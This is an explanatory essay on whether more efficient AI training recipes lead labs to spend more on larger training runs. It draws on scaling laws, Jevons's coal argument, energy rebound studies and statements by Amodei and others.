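# Do More Efficient Training Methods Lead AI Labs to Train Larger Models?

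## What is the claimed loop between better recipes and larger training runs?

Artificial intelligence companies make their most capable models in training runs, long computations on thousands of chips that can cost tens of millions of dollars and sometimes far more. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. A company that finds one can spend less on the same capability, spend the same amount on a more capable model, or spend more because a larger run is now worth the money. Many people in the field think that the leading companies spend more, and that the larger runs then help to produce further efficiency improvements, which lead to still larger runs.

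The argument became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its earlier model V3. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million. According to an essay in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, V3 took about a tenth of the computation of comparable models and still matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B. Shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell by about 17%, and many commentators predicted that AI companies would now need fewer chips. Dario Amodei argued instead, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that cheaper training would lead companies to train smarter models and spend more on them. Amodei has inside knowledge because he runs Anthropic, one of these companies, but he wrote the essay to defend limits on chip sales to China.

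### What a lab pays for

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, software runs the model on a vast body of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape the model's skills and behaviour. One of these is reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Running a finished model to answer users or do work is called inference. Compute is the amount of computation that training and inference take, measured here in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

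To turn FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

These estimates use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for a common Nvidia chip, a utilization of 15% to 35% in pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. A better training method reduces the number of operations needed, while cheaper chips or higher utilization reduce the price of each operation.

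The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small share of what a lab spends on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on such compute in 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, they find 22.6% and 12.3%. Much of the rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

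### Recipes, scaling laws and a twofold gain

A recipe is everything that determines how good a trained model is, apart from the amount of compute: the architecture, the optimizer that adjusts the parameters, the choice of data, and the settings. For instance, DeepSeek's recipe for V3 pushed a design called "mixture of experts" further than before. In this design, only part of the model works on each piece of text.

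For a fixed recipe, performance improves fairly smoothly as compute grows. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls with compute, model size and data. Its simplest form, with compute alone, is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the error, C the compute, E a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α numbers that researchers fit to the results of actual runs. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the error above the floor by the same proportion.

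Amodei gives a version in terms of what a model can do, using illustrative round numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. These points fit a score of 20 + 20 × log₁₀(B) for a budget of B million dollars, so each tenfold increase in budget adds 20 percentage points.

Suppose researchers find a recipe that reaches any given score with half the compute the old recipe needs. The factor by which it cuts compute, here 2, is called its compute-equivalent gain. A lab that had planned a $10 million run has several options.

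| What the lab does | Spending on the run | What the old recipe would need | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old recipe | $10 million | $10 million | 40% |
| Trains the same model for less | $5 million | $10 million | 40% |
| Trains a better model for the same money | $10 million | $20 million | 46% |
| Doubles the budget as well | $20 million | $40 million | 52% |

The third column gives effective compute in dollars, which is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference recipe, here the old one. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds such gains, often about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. Another Epoch AI essay points out that a single multiplier is a simplification because it assumes that the new curve runs parallel to the old one. Some recipes help large runs more than small ones.

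### The links of the loop

Spelled out, the loop has four steps.

1. A better recipe raises the capability that a given budget buys.
2. That makes a larger run more attractive, and the lab adds compute.
3. The more capable model brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips.
4. Larger runs and more experiments yield further improvements to the recipe.

A better recipe stretches a budget almost by definition, but whether a lab then adds compute depends on how it behaves. Amodei's essay gives two different answers. One is that labs put the savings into smarter models "for the same huge cost" they had already planned, which leaves spending unchanged (the third row of the table). The other is that a shift in the curve typically causes companies "to spend more, not less" (the fourth row). Only the fourth row involves a larger training run. The claim is also causal. Training budgets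 might rise every year because investors are generous, even while efficiency gains slow the rise, so the right comparison is with what the same lab would have spent with the old recipe.

The loop requires a better recipe to raise the marginal value of compute, the amount that one more unit adds to the value of the model. It does not require increasing returns to scale, meaning that capability or value rises more than in proportion to the size of a run, though people sometimes assume it does. Returns on Amodei's curve diminish steeply, since every further 20 points costs ten times as much as the last, but a company can still profit from moving up such a curve as long as the next million dollars of compute brings in more than a million.

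On the illustrative curve, the twofold gain adds six points to the score at a budget of $10 million and six points at $100 million. Going from the smaller budget to the larger therefore adds 20 points under either recipe, so the better recipe gives no extra technical reason to choose the larger run. It increases the incentive only if raising the score from 46% to 66% is worth more than raising it from 40% to 60%. Amodei plainly believes that value rises in this way, which is a judgment about the market for intelligence that scaling laws don't cover. He suggests that another factor of ten may separate an undergraduate's skill from that of a PhD.

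OpenAI's chief financial officer gives the clearest statement of the step from better models to more money. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) describes a "flywheel" in which compute leads to stronger models, stronger models lead to better products and wider use, and the resulting revenue funds more compute. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Capacity and revenue rose together, but the pattern would look much the same whether compute was producing the revenue or the revenue was paying for the compute. The capacity also serves customers as well as research. And the flywheel doesn't depend on better recipes, since buying more chips could be enough to keep it going.

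OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) says that investment improves both intelligence and efficiency, and that more capable models help staff find new savings. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped optimize the software that serves OpenAI's models, which cut serving costs by 20%, and helped make text generation more than 15% more efficient. Both savings are on inference, and OpenAI may or may not use the chips and money they free for training.

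The way labs test ideas is better evidence that compute feeds back into training recipes. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI cites this remark to explain why labs need expensive experiments. A lab with more compute can test more ideas at a scale large enough to give informative results. Without this feedback, or without the revenue, a more efficient recipe could still prompt one larger run, but the process would stop there.

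### Four quantities under one name

Much of the disagreement over whether "compute" goes up after an efficiency gain comes from using the word for different things.

When a lab adopts a recipe with a gain of 2, its effective compute doubles, even if it only repeats last year's run on the same chips. The run's FLOP count and the lab's costs stay the same. A chart of rising effective compute therefore isn't evidence that efficiency makes labs train on a larger scale.

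The loop concerns the physical compute used in a lab's largest training run. This depends on how many chips the lab uses, how fast and how busy they are, and how long the run lasts, so it can grow without the lab buying any chips. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It also expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and there are economic reasons not to train for longer than that.

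Training spending depends on the price of a chip-hour as well as the number of operations, and it usually includes experiments. Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. The training figure alone isn't enough to work out the size of Anthropic's largest run. If final runs account for a tenth of a lab's training budget, the lab could double its largest run and increase training spending by only a tenth, or keep spending flat by cutting experiments slightly.

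The AI compute spending figures that make the news include inference as well as training. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus shows a compute bill of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, and commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for future compute and infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Growth on this scale fits with training runs that are getting larger, but it fits equally well with runs that have stopped growing while customers' use takes up the new chips.

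### The performance effect and the access effect

Pilz and colleagues set out what an efficiency gain does for different actors in a short formal model. A company invests i dollars. The price performance of hardware, f_h, turns the dollars into a compute budget, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns the budget into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions improve over time, the curve of performance against investment shifts. This shift has an access effect, meaning that a given performance costs less and more actors can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same shift has a performance effect, meaning that a given investment buys higher performance for every investor, including the largest. A large lab therefore reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized company reaches it after further gains, and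 an individual may reach it later still, by which time the large lab has moved on to higher performance. The model combines cheaper chips with better recipes, which suits a study of how capabilities spread. An analysis of the loop has to separate them because, of the two, only cheaper chips give a lab more physical compute for its money.

The basic model also holds each actor's investment constant, so its performance effect is a better AI model for the same money (the third row of the table), which does not imply larger runs. Pilz and colleagues then observe that investment has grown. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Epoch AI's newsletter essay on DeepSeek uses "performance effect" for a stronger claim, that better algorithms typically make larger runs more lucrative by raising the performance a lab can expect from those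 runs. This is the loop's second step, but the essay acknowledges that no economic law guarantees greater use of a resource after an efficiency gain.

A more efficient method can also help others catch up while giving the leader almost nothing. This happens where performance has a ceiling, as in recognizing handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has a similar effect. It can cut the compute needed to match an existing model many times over, but, as Epoch AI notes, it does not give a frontier lab higher capability for the same compute, because the stronger model has to exist first. The main innovations in DeepSeek's V3, by contrast, should improve even the largest runs, according to the newsletter essay. That is the kind of gain that could give a leading lab a reason to train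 on a larger scale.

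## When does a cheaper recipe make a lab spend more?

A better recipe has two opposing effects on how much a profit-seeking lab spends. Each dollar buys more effective compute, which is a reason to spend more. But the lab also gets more effective compute from its existing budget, and if returns diminish, the next unit is worth less to it than before. The lab will spend more, less or the same depending on which effect is stronger.

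### The condition

Let C be the physical compute in a training run, p the price of one unit of it, and e the efficiency of the recipe, so that a compute-equivalent gain of 2 doubles e. Effective compute is x = eC. Let V(x) be what the resulting model is worth to the lab in dollars, counting everything the lab expects to earn from it. The lab picks C to make this as large as possible:

V(eC) − pC

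It should keep adding compute as long as the next unit brings in more than it costs. One more unit of C adds e units of effective compute, and each of those is worth V′(x), the slope of the value curve at that point. The lab therefore stops where

e × V′(x) = p

Multiplying both sides by C turns the right-hand side into total spending. Since eC is x, the result is

spending = pC = x × V′(x)

One percent of x × V′(x) is approximately the value that 1% more effective compute would add. With a given recipe, 1% more effective compute costs 1% more money, so the lab's budget is best when 1% of it equals that added value.

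The recipe's efficiency now affects spending only through x, the amount of effective compute. A better recipe makes effective compute cheaper, so the lab always ends up with more of it. The lab also spends more if and only if x × V′(x) is larger at the new, higher x than at the old one. If the price of compute stays the same, higher spending means a physically larger run.

When effective compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same width, the slope of the value curve is proportional to x × V′(x). Spending rises with efficiency if the curve bends upward on this chart, meaning that each doubling of effective compute is worth more than the one before. This is a weaker condition than increasing returns to scale, which would require each additional unit to be worth more than the last.

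### What a twofold gain does to the budget

Suppose a lab's best budget under the old recipe is $100 million, and its researchers then find a recipe with a gain of 2. Whether the best budget rises or falls depends on the shape of the value curve.

| How value depends on effective compute x | What the last dollar returns if the budget stays at $100 million | New best budget | Effective compute, in old-recipe dollars |
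|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to x^0.5 | $1.41 | $200 million | $400 million |
| Logarithm of x | $1.00 | $100 million | $200 million |
| Linear in a power-law error, exponent 0.093 | $0.94 | $94 million | $189 million |
| A constant minus b/x | $0.50 | $71 million | $141 million |

If returns grow with the square root of effective compute, doubling effective compute at the old budget makes each further unit worth 0.71 times what it was. But a dollar now buys two units instead of one, so the last dollar returns $1.41 instead of $1. The lab increases its spending until the last dollar returns $1 again, which happens when spending has doubled.

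With a logarithmic curve, every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of value. If efficiency doubles, a dollar buys twice as much effective compute, but each additional unit adds half as much value at the same budget. These effects cancel, so the lab spends the same amount and trains a better model.

In the last row, value approaches a ceiling, and the shortfall halves whenever effective compute doubles. If the lab kept its old budget, each dollar would buy twice as many units of effective compute, but an additional unit would be worth only a quarter as much. The lab therefore cuts its budget to 0.71 of the old level. It still ends up with 41% more effective compute and a better model.

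The third row comes closest to something researchers have measured. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers, the type of model behind most current language systems, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They found that error above its floor falls in proportion to C^(−0.093), where C is compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 19% of the remaining error above the floor, so each improvement is about a fifth smaller than the last. If a lab's income rose linearly as error fell, its value curve would bend slightly downward on the logarithmic chart, and a twofold gain in efficiency would cut spending by about 6%.

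Other estimates of the exponent change this figure only a little. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper that made such fits standard, gives an exponent of about 0.054, which implies that spending would fall by 3% to 4%. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports 0.044 or 0.065 from the same runs, depending on whether the fit includes a floor. A well-known formula that Gundlach and colleagues also use implies an exponent of about 0.154, and spending would then fall by about 9%. With any of these exponents, a lab paid strictly by the drop in error would trim its budget only slightly after each efficiency gain.

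Spending is far more sensitive to efficiency when value follows a power of effective compute. If value is proportional to x^k, where x is effective compute and k is between 0 and 1, a twofold efficiency gain multiplies the budget by 2^(k/(1−k)). The budget rises 8% at k = 0.1, doubles at 0.5, and grows about 500-fold at 0.9. Two people who agree that efficiency makes labs spend more could therefore still disagree enormously about how much, if they assume different values of k.

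In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) derive the value curve for a lab with no competitors. The lab chooses the size of its model and the amount of training data, then sells the text the model generates. Each customer buys only once the model is good enough for that customer's purposes, so a better model lets the lab both charge more and sell more. Leaving aside the cost of serving customers, revenue in this setup rises with the square of the most that anyone would pay. Because of the squaring, revenue bends upward on the logarithmic chart even if the top price rises only with the logarithm of quality. If the top price is proportional to quality, revenue grows roughly as x^0.3, and a twofold efficiency gain raises the best budget by about 35%.

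Hao and Merrill also ask whether the growth of training compute, fivefold a year in Epoch AI's data, could be profitable. In their model, profitable growth is at most 4.1-fold a year if price rises with the logarithm of quality, and 7.6-fold if price is proportional to quality. They conclude that current growth makes sense only if price rises almost in proportion to quality. But those limits apply to dollars, while the fivefold figure is for FLOP. Compute per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year in the same data, so spending grew only about 3.6-fold, which is below both limits. This doesn't show that the spending pays off, because the limits are only upper bounds.

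These calculations assume that the recipe helps runs of every size equally and that competitors' models don't improve. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that a model is valuable only relative to its competitors. If that were strictly true and every lab adopted the new recipe, every lab's effective compute would double and no lab's lead would change. Competition could still keep budgets high, but the recipe would give no lab a reason to change its budget.

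### When no budget is large enough

If value grows in proportion to effective compute, the calculation gives no best size for a run. If each unit of effective compute is worth v dollars, a run earns (ve − p) on every unit of physical compute, so it either loses money at any size or makes more money the larger it gets. A better recipe can turn the loss into a profit. If value grows faster than in proportion, a large enough run is always profitable. In both cases, a lab that has reason to train at all should train at the largest scale its money and chip supply allow.

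Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes in a passage that Hao and Merrill quote that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential". If intelligence rises with the logarithm of effective compute, then value that grows exponentially with intelligence is some power of effective compute, and value that grows faster than exponentially eventually outgrows effective compute itself. Taken literally, Altman's claim implies that no budget would be too large. Hao and Merrill point out that he has a clear interest in the claim and that it isn't well defined.

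If a lab is already spending all the money it can raise, rather than a budget it chose freely, a better recipe gives it a better model for the same money but doesn't directly change the size of the run. The improvement leads to a larger run only if it helps the lab raise more money, for instance because the stronger model attracts customers or investors.

### Jevons's argument about coal

Economists have a name for the condition derived above. Think of effective compute as a good that the lab buys at a price of p/e, which a twofold gain cuts in half. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought goes up when the price falls by 1%. In terms of the value curve it is

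elasticity = −V′(x) ÷ (x × V″(x))

where V″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Above one, the quantity grows by more than the price falls, and total spending goes up. This is the same requirement as a rising x × V′(x). The square-root curve has an elasticity of 2, the logarithm exactly 1, the power-law error about 0.91 and the curve with b/x 0.5.

William Stanley Jevons, a British economist, made the argument about coal in 1865, when many people expected more efficient steam engines to relieve a feared shortage. He reasoned that a better engine makes mechanical power cheaper, so factories find more uses for it, and the additional engines may burn more coal than the better design saves. He called it "a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption, as quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*. British coal consumption had tripled by 1900, according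 to an economist interviewed in Northeastern Global News' *What is Jevons Paradox?*, though British industry would have grown considerably in those years anyway.

People call the outcome the Jevons paradox, but it follows from ordinary supply and demand and only sometimes occurs. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, a column by an economist, notes that the reasoning alone doesn't show whether total use of the input rises or falls. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked Jevons in January 2025, after DeepSeek's models had alarmed investors, and predicted that use of AI would "skyrocket". His prediction is about how much people run AI models, and a lab's customers could run them many times more without giving the lab a reason to make its next training run larger.

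A direct test would measure the elasticity, which we could in principle estimate from a lab's response to chip prices. In this model, halving the price of chips and doubling the efficiency of the recipe both halve the cost of effective compute, so they have the same effect on spending. They differ only in how much physical compute the money buys. Hull and Sattath (2026) looked for such an estimate for their study of cryptocurrency mining, *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, but found none for matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates AI computing. The closest estimates they found were for cloud server rentals. One study put the elasticity for Amazon's service at 1.2 in 2013. Newer studies give averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different types of machine, and about 0.5 in another setting.

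If AI labs responded as the 2013 customers did, doubling training efficiency would raise their spending by about 15%. If they responded like the customers in the newer studies, their spending would fall by between 4% and 29%. The comparison is limited, though, because a company that rents servers to run its existing software is buying more of the same thing, while a lab is buying a model better than any it has. The cloud figures mainly show that the price elasticity of demand for computing can be above or below one.

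### What happened with energy

Energy economists have studied the question for decades. They measure the rebound effect, which Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, defines as

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ potential saving)

The potential saving is what an efficiency improvement would save if people kept using as much heating, lighting or transport as before. A rebound of 30% means that extra use cancels 30% of that saving. A rebound of 100% cancels all of it, and anything higher is the Jevons paradox, which this literature calls backfire. For small efficiency gains in the lab model above, rebound equals the price elasticity, so a logarithmic value curve gives a rebound of 100%.

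Most estimates are lower than that. *The rebound effect in road transport*, an analysis of 76 studies, finds that people offset about 12% of the fuel saving in the short run and 32% in the long run by using their vehicles more. These figures leave out what drivers do with the money they save. A study of British households that Stern reviews includes the energy used to make the other things households buy with their savings, and estimates a rebound of 41% for improvements in gas use, 48% for electricity and 78% for vehicle fuel.

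Rebound estimates for whole economies are higher, because cheaper energy services also change what industries produce and how fast they grow. In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (2021), Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues review the evidence and conclude that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings. Stern reports that simulations typically give between 50% and 100%. Two studies of the United States found rebound of about 100%, one using a model matched to data from 1960 to 2011 and the other using a statistical analysis of monthly figures from 1992 to 2016. Stern considers these approaches the most promising, but adds that it is easy to question whether either study isolated an improvement in efficiency. Studies therefore usually find that efficiency saves energy, but less than engineers predicted, and economists still disagree about whether it backfires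 across entire economies.

This does not show that AI labs will spend less, because rebound differs even between resources that people use in broadly similar ways. According to the Epoch AI newsletter essay on DeepSeek, greater efficiency has often increased the use of water, while better fuel economy in cars tends to just reduce costs. A lab also gains nothing by training the same model twice, because it can copy a finished model almost for free, whereas a driver with a more efficient car can drive further and a factory can install a second engine. The lab's demand for training compute depends on how much a better model is worth, which statistics about coal or petrol don't measure.

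### Substitutes and complements

In the Epoch AI essay, Matthew Barnett rejects the analogy with energy for similar reasons and proposes a different measure, the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily buyers replace other things with AI when AI becomes relatively cheaper. If the elasticity is above one, economists call AI a gross substitute, and people spend a larger share of their money on it when its price falls. If it is below one, AI is a gross complement, and that share shrinks.

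This threshold is nearly the same as Jevons's when the input makes up a small part of total costs. In the simplest model that Stern describes, a firm combines energy with labor and capital, and its short-run rebound is

rebound = σ ÷ (1 − S)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and S is energy's share of costs. With σ at 0.7 and a share of 10%, rebound is 78%. The smaller the share, the closer σ has to be to one before rebound reaches 100%. When Barnett wrote in early 2025, all spending on computing hardware came to about 0.6% of American GDP.

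The elasticity can change as a technology matures. Barnett points out that the price of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on it rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of GDP while prices kept falling. He suggests that demand had become saturated, much as a person with one phone has little use for a second. Something similar could happen to a lab if its value curve bends upward on the logarithmic chart for a while and later flattens. One efficiency gain would then increase its budget, and a later gain of the same size would reduce it.

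Barnett's measure covers everything the economy spends on AI compute, most obviously the inference that businesses buy when software takes over work from staff. Zhang and Zhang describe one way this demand could be very elastic. As the price of running a model falls, developers redesign their products to use longer chains of reasoning, more context and more outside tools, so each task uses more compute. Philip Hanser, an economist interviewed by Northeastern Global News, guesses that AI would use up its efficiency savings if it replaced workers but might not if it assisted them, and he says he doesn't know which will prevail. Either way, an office that buys ten times as much inference from an existing model isn't paying for a larger training run. The extra demand makes a larger run more attractive only if the additional customers would also pay for a better model.

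Barnett links efficiency to training through the performance effect, his claim that better algorithms make large runs more lucrative. But for spending to rise, the efficiency gain has to add more value to a large run than to a small one. With a logarithmic value curve, a twofold gain adds the same value to a $10 million run and a $1 billion run, so spending doesn't rise.

### Amodei's argument on his own numbers

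In his January 2025 essay, Amodei calls the effect of a better recipe "shifting the curve". He thinks labs respond by moving up the curve faster, because more capable models are worth so much. People who expect labs to use fewer chips as AI gets cheaper, he writes, imagine AI as a single product of constant quality.

The height of the value curve explains why labs spend a great deal on training, while their response to an efficiency gain depends on how the curve bends. If value is logarithmic and every model becomes worth twice as much, the best budget doubles, but a better recipe still leaves that budget unchanged.

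In Amodei's coding illustration, each tenfold rise in cost adds 20 points to the score. We can use this to work out how much the value of a point must increase as scores rise for his argument to hold. If every point is worth the same to the lab, value grows with the logarithm of spending. The best budget is then about 8.7 times the worth of one point (20 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), whatever the recipe, so spending stays flat. For example, if a point is worth $11.5 million, the best budget is $100 million. After a twofold efficiency gain, the lab still spends $100 million but scores 66% instead of 60%.

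Companies will "spend more, not less" only if later points are worth more than earlier ones. Suppose the value of a point doubles with every 20 points. A twofold gain in efficiency then raises the best budget from $100 million to about $135 million, and the score to almost 69%. If the value of a point instead grew tenfold with every 20 points, total value would grow as fast as effective compute, and no finite budget would be best. Amodei's claim is therefore consistent with anything from a barely noticeable increase in spending to spending without limit. The line in his example also reaches 100% at $10 billion, so any extra value beyond that would have to come from harder work that the test doesn't include.

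Amodei's two wordings fit different cases. Spending more after a gain requires the upward bend. Keeping the planned budget and putting the savings into smarter models fits either a logarithmic curve or a lab that has reached its financial limit. Amodei hints at the financial limit when he writes that the savings go into smarter models "limited only by the company's financial resources". If so, labs would want much larger runs than they can afford, and budgets would rise each year as more money arrived. Soon after the essay, he told Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that several companies would make models of DeepSeek's quality very cheaply while also spending "much more money" on more powerful ones. This forecast of rising budgets doesn't separate the effect of better recipes from the effect of more capital.

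By February 2026 he was putting more weight on diminishing returns. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei imagined a company that pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it for training. Patel asked why such a company wouldn't devote more than half to training if AI was progressing so quickly. Amodei replied that going to 70% would give it only 1.4 times as much training compute, and that each of the extra $20 billion would be "worth much less to you because of the log-linear setup". On his curve from the previous year, the extra $20 billion would add about three points. He concluded that a company will spend a substantial fraction of its business on training, neither 5% nor 95%. This resembles the logarithmic case, with the value of a point depending on the size of the business. A better recipe would then raise the training budget only to the extent that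 it made the business larger.

Amodei also said that the risk of bankruptcy limits total spending. Companies have to reserve data centers a year or two before they need them, and a company can go bankrupt if its revenue arrives a year later than expected. Fortune (2026) reported this as his explanation for Anthropic's more cautious spending plans. Amodei told Patel that the industry is still scaling up, and that a $1 billion model might be followed by one that costs $10 billion. He expects this growth to level off because the economy can't keep supporting it. Training recipes would keep improving after that, but each new model would cost roughly as much to train as the one before.

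## Does the value of a better model rise fast enough?

For a more efficient training method to raise a lab's spending, each doubling of effective compute has to be worth more to the lab than the one before. Matthew Barnett gives a reason to expect this in his case for higher spending, which appears in the Epoch AI essay on DeepSeek. If models keep improving, they will be able to do work that businesses now pay people to do, which is a far larger market than chatbots.

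### From chatbots to the wage bill

Barnett thinks the performance effect makes large runs more lucrative, and he adds a "substitution effect". As AI gets cheaper and better, customers can afford more of it, and they shift spending to AI from other things they buy that it can replace.

Labor is the largest thing AI could replace. When Barnett wrote in early 2025, AI was useful for only a small share of the economy's tasks, but labs were trying to build agents that could work on a computer for long periods with little oversight. He had earlier argued that automating remote work alone would probably more than double GDP. If AI could do every job, businesses would have reason to spend about as much on compute as they now spend on wages. American workers receive about 60% of GDP, while spending on all computing hardware came to about 0.6%, so compute spending could rise 100-fold, and further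 if the economy grew. He thought better training methods would speed this up, because labs would reach the necessary capabilities sooner and could use each success to raise money for the next training run.

This argument implies that the value curve bends upward. A model that is almost good enough to do an accountant's job may earn little from accounting firms, while a slightly better one could sell to all of them. The argument also links demand for AI to training, because these firms won't buy until a better model exists.

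How strongly efficiency would then affect budgets depends on how much effective compute full automation requires, which Barnett does not estimate. Suppose, very roughly, that a model's value rises in proportion to the economy's spending on compute. If it takes 10,000 times as much effective compute for that spending to rise from 0.6% to 60% of GDP, value grows on average as the square root of effective compute, and a twofold efficiency gain doubles a lab's optimal budget. If it takes a trillion times as much, the same gain raises the budget by about 15%.

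The wage bill is also a high estimate of what AI companies could earn. An employer might be willing to pay a worker's full salary for software that does the same job, but if several labs sell such software, competition will push the price down toward the cost of running it. Spending on compute would then approach the wage bill only if businesses had AI do far more work than the people it replaced had done.

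Barnett says his conclusion is conditional. If deep learning stalls at roughly the level of existing chatbots, he expects better algorithms to make chatbots cheaper and total spending on compute to decline.

### What happened to computers

The history of computing, which Barnett raises himself, is the best argument against him. Decades of data supported the belief that spending on computing would keep rising as hardware improved, but after 2000 computing's share of American GDP fell even though computers kept getting cheaper. Barnett's main evidence about AI is a similar trend, in which spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while training methods improved. This shows that greater efficiency doesn't always lower spending, but the trend could end as it did for computing.

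AI could follow the same path. In the scenario Barnett describes, spending rises for a while as labs train new models and sign up more users. Eventually nearly everyone has a good language model for routine tasks, and a method that halves the compute needed to run it mainly halves the compute people use. Training budgets could also shrink if customers can't tell the next model from the current one in their own work. A lab would then gain little by making the next model better, and may as well use a more efficient training method to save money.

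Although computing shrank relative to the economy, by Barnett's account it still grew modestly in absolute terms, which is the more relevant measure because a lab sets its budget in dollars. Demand for more machines also differs from demand for better ones, since a person who has no use for a second phone may still pay for a better one.

Barnett answers that computing could have kept growing as a share of GDP only if important new uses had appeared quickly, and that replacing human labor would be an exceptionally important use. But ordinary computers also took over much clerical work, and spending on them still peaked at around 1% of GDP. His answer therefore depends on AI replacing workers across much of the economy, including in the tasks that earlier software did not take over.

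### Whether a large budget keeps its advantage

Customers might always want better models and still have little reason to pay for the largest runs, if cheaper runs come close enough. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare two imaginary developers that both start with a training budget of $1,000. One keeps its budget constant, and the other multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from chips that deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and from recipes that become 2.8 times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year for the first developer and 14-fold for the second. Both follow the scaling law

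L(C) = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

The gap between their errors grows for a little over three years and then shrinks. At its peak, the richer developer is spending about 70 times as much as the other, and the gap is about 24% of the error above the floor that both started with. After ten years, the richer developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap has fallen to about 10% of that starting error. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the gap peaks after about ten years.

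If two developers' budgets stay fixed and everyone adopts training methods that are twice as efficient, the richer developer's lead shrinks by about 10%. If customers paid a lab in proportion to this lead, shared improvements in training methods would weaken its reason to outspend its rivals, whereas the loop requires them to strengthen it.

The evidence for convergence is stronger for using models than for training them. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best overall score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with the best score among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They found that the gap had closed quickly. For training, they had to use model size as a rough substitute for compute, and the gap seemed constant or growing, a result they call inconclusive. They are also unsure whether their argument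 applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model skills beyond imitating human text.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same MIT group, proves that the performance gap between a growing budget and a fixed one must eventually vanish on any measure with an upper limit. If the measure has no limit, then under mild conditions the gap vanishes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

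Models' scores on a test with a maximum score will therefore converge in the long run, whatever happens to the models' usefulness. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025), for example, finds that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two points on MMLU-Pro, but its fitted curve levels off near 95%, so the best models have few points left to gain. In chess, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so more compute doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people, though it may still help against another chess program. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the commercial case for ever more compute depends on which kinds of performance labs can sell.

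### Small improvements over long tasks

The length of task a model can complete has no obvious upper limit, and customers might well pay for it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small gains in accuracy add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is therefore

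H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 138 steps. On a test of single steps, a gain of half a percentage point looks like diminishing returns, but it doubles the length of task the model can finish.

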